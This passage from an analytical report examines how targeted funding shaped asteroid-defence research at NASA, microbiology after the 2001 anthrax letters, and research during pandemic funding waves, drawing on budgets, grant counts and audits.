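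Dreier objects that the White House had already settled on $40 million for fiscal 2014 when the meteor exploded. Fiscal 2015 was the first budget that officials could have drawn up entirely after Chelyabinsk, and by his figures they asked for $40 million, slightly less than the year before. They then asked for $50 million in each of the next three years. The explosion made the field more respectable, but its effect on the budget is hard to see.

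SpaceNews reported in 2019 that funding for asteroid defence had stayed in place after the Asteroid Redirect Mission faded away. If the search had existed only to serve astronauts, it should have shrunk at that point, so the law, public concern or budgetary habit must have sustained it. Public concern can't explain the rise in funding by itself. A Pew survey in 2023 found that 60 per cent of Americans considered monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, but Pew had found much the same in 2018, when the budget was half as large.

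Congress has a stronger claim to credit for the growth, at least since 2017. It gave $36 million more than the White House requested over fiscal 2017 and 2018 together. According to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, NEO Surveyor needed $170 million for 2023, NASA asked for $40 million, and Congress provided $90 million. Support came from both parties, and several Republicans on the House science committee wrote to complain that NASA was neglecting the search. Dreier's view that growth came mostly at NASA's request fits the years from 2010 to 2014 better than the years since.

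Even then, money from Congress did not always reach the project. The Alliance for Space Development's lobbying paper *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor* says that Congress approved $142 million for the telescope in fiscal 2022 but that NASA did not let the project use most of it.

### A deflection test before a search telescope

DART launched in November 2021 and hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos in September 2022, the first time anyone had deliberately changed an asteroid's orbit. NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding asteroids, goes back to a 2016 concept study for NEOCam and has not yet launched. This looks like the wrong order, since an asteroid has to be found before it can be deflected.

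The telescope struggled to get funded because it had to compete as science. Its backers repeatedly entered it in Discovery, a NASA programme that chooses planetary missions for their scientific value. It reached the last round and won money for further study, but was never selected. NASA took it on outside that competition in September 2019. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* partly credits the enthusiasm of Jim Bridenstine, NASA's administrator at the time.

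The delay made the telescope more expensive. In 2021 NASA expected it to cost $0.9 billion to $1 billion and to launch in the first half of 2026. By November 2022 the expected cost was $1.6 billion and the launch was due by June 2028 at the latest. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) attributes these changes to a shortage of funds. In fiscal 2023 the project received $84 million less than NASA had projected it would need, and rearranging the work added $136 million to two contracts.

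Whether DART distorted the field depends on the budget used for comparison. A former member of a task force on asteroid defence told Defense Media Network that about $200 million a year for ten years would pay for a space-based search for asteroids and a demonstration of deflection. NASA received about a quarter of that total, $478 million, for asteroid defence in the ten fiscal years to 2019, and a third of the $478 million went to DART. The whole field was short of money, the search most of all.

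DART probably did not take money from the search telescope, NEO Surveyor. Congress started DART without waiting for NASA, probably because of the Maryland laboratory, and would likely have appropriated nothing in its place. DART also turned asteroid defence into a programme that builds spacecraft, with its own place in the budget, and NEO Surveyor became the programme's second mission. The laboratory's interest in DART therefore probably brought the telescope forward.

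Planetary scientists might have done worse if left to choose for themselves. The NASA Office of Inspector General cites evidence that NASA and scientists are biased towards exploration and against applied work. Planetary scientists agree their priorities in a survey every ten years, and these surveys gave asteroid defence little weight until the one for 2023 to 2032. As with the imaginary dam researchers, the specialists' own preferences caused much of the gap between the work funded and the work needed.

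### The charge of helping space weapons

Felicity Mellor, a scholar of science communication, argued in 2007 that a small group of astronomers had promoted the asteroid threat through stories of rescue by technology, like those in science fiction, and that such stories needed a weapon for their ending. Despite worries about putting weapons in space, the astronomers met repeatedly with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. In her view, this helped make space weapons seem legitimate.

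If she is right, the field's independence and public credibility suffered, but not because of an influx of money. The early contacts came before 1998, while NASA still had no sustained search programme. A field looking for allies may be as easy to influence as one that already has a rich patron.

Astronomers have a practical answer to the charge. An asteroid discovered late might be too close for anything except a nuclear explosive to work, and weapons scientists are the people who understand those. NASA's later work also counts against the charge, since DART carried no explosive and a collision is still the only method NASA has demonstrated. But the connection remains, as the US government's 2023 strategy gives the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, a part in developing ways to deflect or break up asteroids.

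### One full-time official and a telescope

The new money has gone into hardware much more than into people. In May 2025 NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant, supported by a contractor and part-time staff. The programme also had one official in charge in 2014, when its budget was about a seventh of the 2026 request. This comparison exaggerates the strain, because NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) manages the telescope. But the NASA Office of Inspector General found that staff shortages were holding up long-range planning. Another NASA office drafted a critical study of the arrangements in 2023 but never released it, because it expected senior managers to object.

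In early 2025, astronomers calculated that a newly discovered asteroid, 2024 YR4, might hit the Earth in December 2032. It was then thought to be 40 to 90 metres across. The odds passed 1 per cent in January, which prompted NASA to issue formal warnings to other agencies and governments for the first time. They peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell to almost nothing within days, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). Jared Isaacman, who later became NASA's administrator, wrote that asteroid defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded", and a House subcommittee held a hearing in May.

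The budget that followed fits Dreier's pattern. The White House kept the NEO Surveyor telescope but proposed cancelling OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft on its way to study the asteroid Apophis, which will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. Congress saved OSIRIS-APEX with $20 million. NASA projected that asteroid defence funding would fall from $346 million in fiscal 2027 to $81 million in 2028, once the telescope was built, and no new mission was due to follow.

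For fiscal 2027 the White House has proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46 per cent. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 missions that would probably end. The proposal keeps NEO Surveyor along with two other missions close to launch, so it may have been spared more because it is nearly finished than because of its purpose. Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, reports that a House committee's bill would give NEO Surveyor $283.7 million. Congress has not yet agreed a full budget, and the current stopgap ends on 11 December, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*.

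The telescope is nearly ready. Engineers were assembling and testing it in May, when JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gave September 2027 as the earliest launch date. Its sunshade was ready in October, according to NASA (2026).

### A target anyone can check

NASA met its first target, to find 90 per cent of asteroids over a kilometre wide, in about 12 years. It missed its second, to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By its own estimate, it had found 24 per cent of them by September 2014 and 45 per cent by April 2025. At that pace it would reach 90 per cent in the late 2040s. NEO Surveyor is meant to reach 90 per cent within 12 years of operation, or around 2040, two decades after the legal deadline.

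Counting the asteroids found limits how far a funder's motives can distort the work. If a search finds an asteroid because astronauts might visit it, the orbit still goes into the same public catalogue as all the others. The funder can change how fast the search goes, but cannot easily pass off a slow search as a success. When the navy neglected marine biology, few people noticed until somebody needed to know about whales. NASA's shortfall, by contrast, is a published percentage, and after the agency missed its deadline Congress ordered it to report every year until it reaches 90 per cent.

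The protection extends only to work that counts towards the target. Most of the strategy has no comparable target, and the auditors found little or no means of measuring progress on four of NASA's eight asteroid defence goals. The percentage also depends on an estimate of how many asteroids exist, and it hides large differences by size. In early 2017, Physics Today's *Effort in asteroid defense under way despite funding constraints* reported that astronomers had found about half of the objects between 300 metres and a kilometre wide, about 15 per cent of those between 140 and 300 metres, and fewer than 1 per cent of those of 70 metres or less. 2024 YR4 and the object that exploded over Chelyabinsk were both too small to count towards the legal target.

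## What did bioterrorism money do to microbiology?

Funding for bioterrorism research in American microbiology increased sharply after 2001. Nobody could measure its effect on the field with a single percentage, as astronomers do for progress in the asteroid search, so both critics and the funder counted grants. The critics found that most research on bacteria had shrunk, but the funder found that it had grown.

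In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. The spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. President George W. Bush's administration and Congress responded by funding research on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other agents that might serve as weapons. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent almost all its share of this money through its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

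NIAID's biodefence budget rose 28-fold in two years. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) put the new money at $1.7 billion, a sum that AIDS research took 20 years to reach. The table's figures come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), the institute's reply to its critics. The grant columns count research project grants, the main kind that university scientists apply for.

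| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget ($ million) | Other NIAID budget ($ million) | Biodefence grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (grants estimated) | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

### The letter from 758 microbiologists

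In February 2005, 758 scientists sent NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, an open letter, which *Science* published on 4 March. All had held NIH grants for work on bacteria or fungi, or had served on the committees that award such grants. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. He searched NIH's public grant database for awards reviewed by any of four panels, and compared fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with the period from 2001 to January 2005.

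| Grants for research on | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 | 15-fold rise |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | 27 per cent fall |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | 41 per cent fall |

Model microbes, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli*, are organisms that biologists study to learn how cells work in general. The signatories called the shift "a misdirection of NIH priorities". One of them, the Princeton microbiologist Bonnie Bassler, compared the five anthrax deaths with the millions of deaths from malaria, cholera and other infections, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*.

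*Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities* (Ross, 2007) quotes their three demands in full. They wanted new NIH programmes for basic microbiology, a definition of biodefence wide enough to include basic microbiology, and a merger of the panels that judged biodefence proposals with those that judged basic research. The second demand would have relabelled a large amount of basic research as biodefence.

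### What NIAID replied

Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, said that the money was new and that the government had already decided to spend it on biodefence. If NIH had turned it down, he said, other departments would have spent it without NIH's peer review. NIAID added that its non-biodefence budget had grown by more than 50 per cent between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the rest of NIH.

NIAID also objected to Ebright's counting method. His four panels handled only some of the applications on how bacteria work, and by 2004 NIAID was using 30 panels for that subject, up from 21 in 2000. The database was a poor tool for sorting grants by subject, because a search for "plague" also found projects that mentioned the disease without studying the microbe behind it. The second period was also eight months shorter than the first.

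NIAID also disputed the letter's division between biodefence and public health. Its biodefence money paid for work on more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and *Salmonella*. The letter's appendix listed tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis as diseases of high public-health importance, and all three received biodefence money. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's spending outside its own laboratories rose by 105 per cent on tuberculosis, 270 per cent on *Salmonella* and 560 per cent on *Shigella*. NIAID did not give the dollar amounts, so the largest rises may have started from very little. The increases are still evidence against any claim that anthrax research had deprived tuberculosis research of money.

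NIAID's answer on the review panels was weaker. It said NIH's central review office had no separate biodefence panels, but two months later NIH's list of reorganised panels included one called "Bacterial Biodefense Agents".

### Counting the awards again

NIAID was right about the periods. At a steady rate, NIH would make 13 per cent fewer awards in four years and four months than in five years. The letter's percentages come straight from the raw counts (289 is 41 per cent below 490), so Ebright had not allowed for this. With that correction, the 27 per cent fall becomes about 16 per cent, the 41 per cent fall becomes about 32 per cent, and the rise for bioweapon agents goes from 15-fold to 17-fold. Even if NIH had made no awards in the last four months, the two falls would still be 9 and 26 per cent.

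The letter's dates also bias the comparison the other way, because its second period includes two years before fiscal 2003, when most of the new money arrived. If biodefence did cause a fall, the letter's method understates it.

The choice of panels matters more. NIH (2005) published the four standing panels' awards in May of that year and separately listed those of temporary panels that worked alongside them. Two of the standing panels dealt with microbial physiology and genetics, and the other two with bacteriology and mycology, the study of fungi.

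| Fiscal year | Physiology and genetics, standing | Physiology and genetics, temporary | Bacteriology and mycology, standing | Bacteriology and mycology, temporary | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 90 | 29 | 132 | 25 | 276 |
| 2001 | 83 | 14 | 145 | 13 | 255 |
| 2002 | 82 | 24 | 143 | 15 | 264 |
| 2003 | 67 | 64 | 77 | 133 | 341 |
| 2004 | 41 | 45 | 78 | 78 | 242 |

Ebright seems to have missed the awards made by temporary panels. From 2001 to 2004, the standing panels made 273 awards in physiology and genetics and 443 in bacteriology and mycology, close to his counts of 289 and 457, which cover four more months. The standing panels' yearly awards fell by 46 per cent between 2000 and 2004, but much of that work had moved to the temporary panels. Together, the two kinds of panel averaged 276 awards a year from 2001 to 2004, the same number as in 2000.

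These totals do not prove that biodefence left other research unharmed, because some of the temporary panels' awards went to biodefence projects and NIH's table does not show how many. In 2004 the panels made 12 per cent fewer awards than in 2000. If all the temporary panels' awards in 2004 were for biodefence, and none of those in 2000 were, other research lost 57 per cent of its awards from these panels. The real loss must be between 12 and 57 per cent, and some of the missing projects may have won funding through the panels that Ebright did not count.

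According to NIH's table, 384 of the 539 awards in physiology and genetics from 2000 to 2004 came from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a separate part of NIH that funds basic research. NIAID funded only 113. The steepest fall reported in the letter was therefore mostly in research that depended on an institute whose budget the biodefence money had not affected. That institute's awards through these panels fell from 84 in 2003 to 65 in 2004.

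NIH blamed the end of a five-year doubling of its whole budget, which had reduced new grants in every subject. Growth in NIH's non-biodefence budget slowed from 15 per cent in 2001 to under 2 per cent in 2005. Some scientists inside NIH seem to have taken a similar view. According to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*, 77 of them also wrote to Zerhouni to protest against the neglect of basic science, but did not blame biodefence for it.

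Whatever the cause, grants became harder to win. The four panels and their temporary partners reviewed 876 applications in 2000 and funded 32 per cent of them. In 2004 they reviewed 982 and funded 25 per cent. Carol Gross, a signatory who studied *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco, had kept her own grants but said it was "very, very difficult for young people entering the field", as UCSF (2005) reported.

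NIAID's own count of its non-biodefence grants, in the first table above, rose from 3,242 in 2001 to 3,478 in 2003 and then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID attributed the fall to inflation while budgets were flat, and its figures fit that explanation. The average non-biodefence grant cost about $426,000 in 2003 and $494,000 in 2005, so NIAID spent more in total on fewer grants.

The count does not settle the argument, because it covers everything NIAID did outside biodefence, including HIV, allergies and immunology, so basic bacteriology could have shrunk while the total held steady. The count also changes slowly, since it includes grants from earlier years that were still running. In 2004 NIAID made 845 new non-biodefence awards, a quarter of the 3,376 it was funding. NIAID had also moved some work on dangerous microbes from its general budget to the biodefence budget. Moving a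 grant lowers the non-biodefence count without stopping any research, and it frees general money for something else. Miller (2005), in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, compared the two sides' figures and concluded that it was "certainly not a clear picture".

### Did microbiology lose anything?

NIAID's research outside biodefence had more money after the surge than before it. Its share of the institute's budget fell from 98 per cent in 2001 to 61 per cent in 2005 only because biodefence funding grew much faster. The letter's claim that biodefence diverted funds from other research is therefore mostly wrong in dollar terms.

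NIAID's reply left out one clear exception. In 2003 the White House told NIAID to pay for a new anthrax vaccine. Fauci had arranged for an extra $250 million, but Congress removed it on the grounds that NIH should not be buying medicines, leaving him with what he called "an unfunded mandate". He spread the cost, by then $233 million, over two years. Half of the first year's share came out of AIDS and other non-biodefence research. If he split the cost equally between the two years, that was about $58 million, or 2 per cent of the non-biodefence budget. NIAID found the money partly by cutting new grants short by six months, even those of some anthrax researchers. The sum was small, but NIAID's later statement that biodefence "did not and will not divert resources" was untrue.

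The letter is much stronger as evidence of what microbiologists would have chosen. According to Ross, whose report relies heavily on Ebright, the signatories included a majority of the 1,143 scientists whom NIH funded to study how bacteria and fungi work and cause disease. They would plainly have spent $1.5 billion a year differently. But they stood to gain from the change they wanted, and nobody had offered them the money to spend as they chose. Fauci's point holds here too. The realistic alternative was the same programme in another department, where university microbiologists might have had less say, so the complaint was really against Congress and the White House.

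The hardest question is what the country needed, and the two sides had different problems in mind. Bassler's comparison of death tolls makes sense if the problem is infectious disease, but past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of a rare attack that might kill a great many people. The same test would leave asteroid defence with almost nothing. The choice depends on how likely such an attack was, and the government had hardly tried to find out. According to a monograph from the Strategic Studies Institute, part of the US Army War College, the federal government spent almost $30 billion in four years on defence against biological attack, "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis".

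A *Washington Post* editorial accused the microbiologists of failing to understand the threat. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that intelligence officials had softened their own warnings in testimony to Congress that February. Neither side could point to an agreed estimate of the threat, so nobody can show whether $1.6 billion a year for biodefence was too much or enough.

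Ebright and more than 50 other microbiologists met NIH officials after the letter and listed the opportunities they thought the agency was missing. Ebright said that no substantive change had followed by 2007.

### More laboratories and nobody in charge

The surge also paid for laboratory buildings. Biosafety level 3 laboratories, which have controlled access and filtered or one-way air, are for work with anthrax and other germs that can spread through the air and kill. Level 4, the highest, is for agents such as Ebola. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted both kinds in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

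| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| Of which at universities | 120 | 474 |
| Organisations running them | 150 | 242 |
| People cleared to work with the most dangerous agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |

The number of laboratories more than tripled, while the number of cleared people rose by only 24 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because each organisation decides whether to count a suite of rooms as one laboratory or several. The figures also leave out level 3 laboratories that hold none of the agents on the government's control list, and officials did not know how many of those there were. The number of level 4 laboratories rose from five in 2008 to seven by June 2009, and GAO expected 13 once those under construction were finished.

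GAO's auditors said that nobody could tell whether the country had too many laboratories. Each agency had built what it thought it needed with whatever money Congress approved, and no agency had compared the total with national needs or worked out the combined risk of accidents and theft. GAO granted that this was understandable in the emergency of 2001, but more than seven years later it still found no such assessment. The grants lacked a baseline too, but the omission matters more for laboratories because each additional one adds some risk.

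GAO repeatedly criticized the oversight of high-containment labs. Research Professional News (2013) reported that GAO had found persistent gaps in oversight and no national standards. After safety lapses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, GAO again described the oversight as fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. In 2016 GAO told individual departments to fix their own safety policies. Kuiken (2024), in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, still listed a single federal framework as one option for Congress. The government wrote a new policy for the riskiest pathogen research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The White House issued an executive order on the subject the day before (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

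### The suspect was a biodefence scientist

The FBI spent seven years looking for whoever had posted the anthrax. Investigators traced the spores to a single flask at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher who kept the flask, had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment.

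The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) gives Bruce Ivins's career as one motive for the 2001 anthrax attacks. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, critics were attacking the vaccine, and he feared that the programme would close. After the attacks, the programme was "suddenly rejuvenated". If the department is right, a researcher in a struggling field created the emergency that brought the field its money.

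No court ever tested the case. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* quotes Ivins's lawyer, who said there was no evidence against his client, and Rush Holt, a New Jersey congressman, who doubted that the evidence would stand up in court. The department's account of the motive also rests on Ivins's emails and remarks to friends, which show that he was worried about his programme but not that he killed to save it. The accusation still weakened the argument for expansion, because training more people to handle anthrax, the obvious response to an outside attacker, also increases the number of possible inside attackers.

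Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues (2008), in *Biodefense Research*, answered that the risk from outside laboratories was greater and that harsh new rules would do more damage than any single incident. All five authors sat on the government's advisory board for biosecurity, and one had commanded the institute where Ivins worked. They had relevant expertise and an interest in the outcome. Their editorial gives no figures for either risk.

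### What the money bought

Casadevall and colleagues credited biodefence with providing laboratories and a trained workforce that served research on all infectious diseases. They also credited it with a better understanding of the immune system and with studies of anthrax toxin that had revealed new ways of attacking cancer. These claims are plausible, but they do not rebut the signatories' view that money for basic microbiology would have produced more such discoveries.

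Anthrax research expanded. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* records a marked rise in vaccine papers after 2000, with the United States publishing the most. Dias and colleagues, in *Pathogen Security*, found that papers on anthrax and Ebola also became much more expensive to produce. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia that the new security rules did not cover, which allows for some of the general rise in research costs.

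| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

Security rules probably explain some of the extra cost, since they required background checks, security plans and inspections. But their effect can't be separated from that of the funding surge using these figures. Much of the new money went into buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which yield few papers, and papers appear years after the grants that pay for them. A vaccine programme could therefore do what Congress wanted and still look wasteful by this measure.

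## Why does pandemic money come in waves, and what do the waves do to research?

The anthrax letters brought microbiologists a surge of money because the government feared another attack. Natural outbreaks also bring money, which usually drains away once the outbreak ends. The best-known description of this cycle is *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, a group of experts convened by the World Bank. The group wrote that governments throw money at a serious outbreak and then neglect preparedness "when the news headlines move on". *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), by Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, describes similar bursts of interest in bioterrorism after a white supremacist bought plague bacteria in 1995 and again after the anthrax letters.

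Preparedness is easy to cut because people don't notice the outbreaks it prevents, and health ministers have more visible things to pay for. Cost is not the main obstacle, since the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness thought a country with a working health system might need to spend less than $1 per person a year. Yet by April 2017, a year after the West African Ebola epidemic, only three countries (Tanzania, Pakistan and Eritrea) had worked out what their preparedness plans would cost. The group doubted that better arguments would be enough. It wanted credit ratings and World Bank lending to reflect a country's readiness for outbreaks, to give finance ministers a reason to care.

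### Money in, money out

American budgets show the cycle. After the anthrax letters, Congress expanded the grants that help states and cities prepare for health emergencies to about $940 million in fiscal 2002. By 2019 the grants had fallen to $675 million, although SARS, a flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika had all struck in between. While the grants shrank, Congress approved large emergency sums during outbreaks, including $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. When Zika spread in 2016, the White House asked for $1.9 billion in February and Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September. In the meantime, officials moved about $590 million from other programmes, most of it left over from Ebola.

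COVID-19 brought far larger sums. By the end of June 2021, funders around the world had committed $14 billion to research and another $173 billion to vaccines and treatments, according to a tally quoted in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021). In 2012, the US government had spent nearly $6 billion on biosecurity of every kind, according to an early review by Coefficient Giving. The Biden administration tried to sustain the funding in 2022 by requesting $88 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress did not approve it.

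The money has since fallen. In March 2025 NIH cancelled grants, including those of nine centres searching for antiviral drugs, on the grounds that the pandemic was over. *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* had described the centres' $577 million award as a sign of continued commitment. In August the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, warned that growing scrutiny of such research might threaten decades of progress.

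The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. That budget covers much more than outbreaks, so the cut to preparedness money may be larger or smaller than a fifth.

### Who moved into COVID-19 research

Ioannidis and colleagues counted authors in Scopus, a large database of scientific papers. By 1 August 2021 it listed about 210,000 publications on COVID-19 by 720,801 authors, more than 7 per cent of everyone who had published on any subject since the start of 2020. The team also compared COVID-19 with five other diseases by counting how many scientists with at least five full papers published on each disease for the first time in a given year. For COVID-19 the figure was 245,222 in 2020. The highest for any of the other diseases was 17,968, for HIV/AIDS in 2016.

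Earlier waves were smaller and tended to arrive late. The number of scientists publishing on H1N1 flu peaked in 2011, two years after the pandemic began, and the number publishing on Zika peaked in 2017, after the emergency had ended. Papers take time to appear, so the researchers had started work earlier than these dates suggest.

About 28 per cent of people who wrote COVID-19 papers published them mainly outside the three subfields in which they had done most of their work. One was an expert on solar cells who wrote about infections among healthcare staff. Some of this is harmless, since an architect may have useful things to say about ventilation. But the team that made the estimate worried about people analysing medical data without knowing the subject, and about journals using similar people as reviewers. The team did not assess the papers' quality, and it could not tell whether the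 authors had dropped their old work or added COVID-19 to it.

### Did other research suffer?

*The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) compares research output before and after January 2020, using 3.6 million papers published in 2019 and 2020. It sorts 28,318 medical subject headings by how often each appeared on the same paper as a COVID-19 heading. Output on the subjects closest to COVID-19 grew about 6.5-fold, while papers on unrelated subjects fell by 10 to 12 per cent and reports of clinical trials on them fell by 24 per cent.

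The comparison between the two groups is good evidence that subjects close to COVID-19 grew faster. The fall in output in the other subjects is weaker evidence of crowding out, because it comes from comparing them only with themselves a year earlier. Lockdowns closed laboratories regardless of field, and journals rushed COVID-19 papers into print, which may have delayed other papers.

Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas (2023), in *Collateral damage*, found that publication rates fell abruptly in every area they examined, which fits the lockdown explanation. They had expected medical research to lose more than other sciences, because the emergency drew on its money and staff. According to *Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, about 80 per cent of clinical trials stopped or were disrupted, and many researchers switched to the virus because studying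 it was the only way to reopen their laboratories. Their switch had more to do with laboratory access than with the promise of a grant.

The strongest evidence of diversion comes from grants. Riccaboni and Verginer looked for papers that acknowledged grants already in use before 2019, which could not have been awarded for COVID-19. Relative to unrelated subjects, the number of such papers roughly tripled in the subjects closest to the virus. Money meant for other research therefore funded part of the early surge. This was probably the right choice in 2020, but it left less money for other projects.

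### How bad was the rushed work?

In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021) matched 539 COVID-19 papers from the first months of the pandemic with 539 papers of the same design that the same journals had published a year earlier. Journals accepted the COVID-19 papers in a median of 13 days, against 110 for the earlier papers. The COVID-19 papers also scored lower on standard quality checklists. Case series, which describe a group of patients without a comparison group, averaged 3.3 points out of 5, against 4.3 a year earlier. Studies that followed groups of patients over time averaged 5.8 out of 8, against 7.1.

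These scores make the research look more careless than it was. One of the five points for a case series depends on following patients for long enough, and 57 per cent of the COVID-19 papers earned it, against 97 per cent of the others. That item accounts for about 40 per cent of the gap, and nobody could have followed patients for a year when the disease was five months old. The rest of the gap is harder to excuse. For example, the COVID-19 papers were less likely to explain how patients had been chosen, which would have taken little time.

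A later study of clinical trials, *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (Smith, DeVito and colleagues, 2023), suggests the opposite. It compared registered drug trials for COVID-19 with two sets of earlier trials, using methods fixed before the data analysis.

| Share of drug trials with | COVID-19 trials (%) | Trials of any condition, 2019 (%) | Trials of similar conditions, 2016–2019 (%) |
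|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison group | 87 | 75 | 88 |
| Random allocation | 82 | 70 | 83 |
| Some form of blinding | 45 | 46 | 61 |
| Registration before the start | 68 | 74 | 67 |

COVID-19 trials look better designed than the average trial of 2019, but no better than earlier trials for conditions such as pneumonia and flu, and fewer of them kept patients or doctors from knowing who was receiving the drug. Smith and colleagues called their findings inconclusive. Trial registrations also record what researchers planned, which may differ from what they did.

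Duplication may have wasted more effort than poor design. By the end of June 2020, one American registry listed 230 COVID-19 trials involving hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug made famous by early, badly designed research. The median COVID-19 trial in Smith and colleagues' sample planned to enrol 100 people. If one patient in ten dies, about five would die in each half of such a trial, and a drug that halved the death rate would reduce deaths in the treated half to two or three. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. RECOVERY, a single British trial, could give clear answers because it enrolled thousands of patients. In June 2020, its researchers showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among the sickest patients and that hydroxychloroquine did not help.

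Small trials were already common before COVID-19, and the median trial in 2019 had only 80 participants. The surge led to many more small trials, and nobody was in a position to combine them. By July 2021, a database of public and charitable grants held 10,608 COVID-19 projects from 201 funders, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*.

### Vaccines in under a year

Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions from which the body's cells make a piece of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise it. The approach was decades old, and *How Did We Get Here* traces it through publicly funded research from the discovery of mRNA in 1961 to a French team's first mRNA vaccines in 1993. Because mRNA is fragile, it also needed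 a protective coating of fat, and *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* credits decades of work on these fatty particles and on making mRNA more stable.

Private investors were also patient. Neither BioNTech nor Moderna, the companies behind the two vaccines, had ever brought a product to market. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* reports that investors had still supported each for about ten years. BioNTech lost roughly €180 million in 2019 alone.

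The Covid-19 mRNA vaccines depended on the surge of pandemic money as well as on earlier steady funding. By 2019, decades of steady funding had produced no approved mRNA vaccine for any disease. The surge paid for trials with tens of thousands of volunteers and for factories that started production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Few investors would have taken that risk for a disease that might fade away, as SARS had.

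### What a wave leaves unfinished

After SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003 and then disappeared, most of the interest in coronaviruses faded. A team in Texas led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had made a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find the money to test it in people. The vaccine might not have worked against the virus that causes COVID-19, but a finished trial would have given researchers some evidence about the safety of coronavirus vaccines by January 2020, which they instead had to gather during the emergency.

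Surveillance lapses in a similar way. The US Agency for International Development spent about $200 million over ten years on PREDICT, a programme that looked for dangerous viruses in animals and trained laboratories abroad to detect them. It was closing in autumn 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. Nobody can show that PREDICT would have caught the virus, but a network of trained people takes a long time to rebuild.

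Health departments also lose staff hired with emergency money. In March 2025 the US government tried to take back about $11 billion of COVID-era grants, mostly from states. Within days, Minnesota's health department sent layoff notices to 170 people. A court later blocked the cuts in the states that sued, but such insecure jobs make it hard to build a career in disease control.

These losses are distortions by the strictest baseline, which is what the problem needs. Money that comes after an outbreak begins is late for that outbreak, and if it stops when the outbreak does, it buys little protection against the next one. For example, NIH invited proposals for the antiviral centres in July 2021, made the awards in May 2022 and cancelled them less than three years later, although drug discovery usually takes longer than that.

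### A private funder that did not wait for an outbreak

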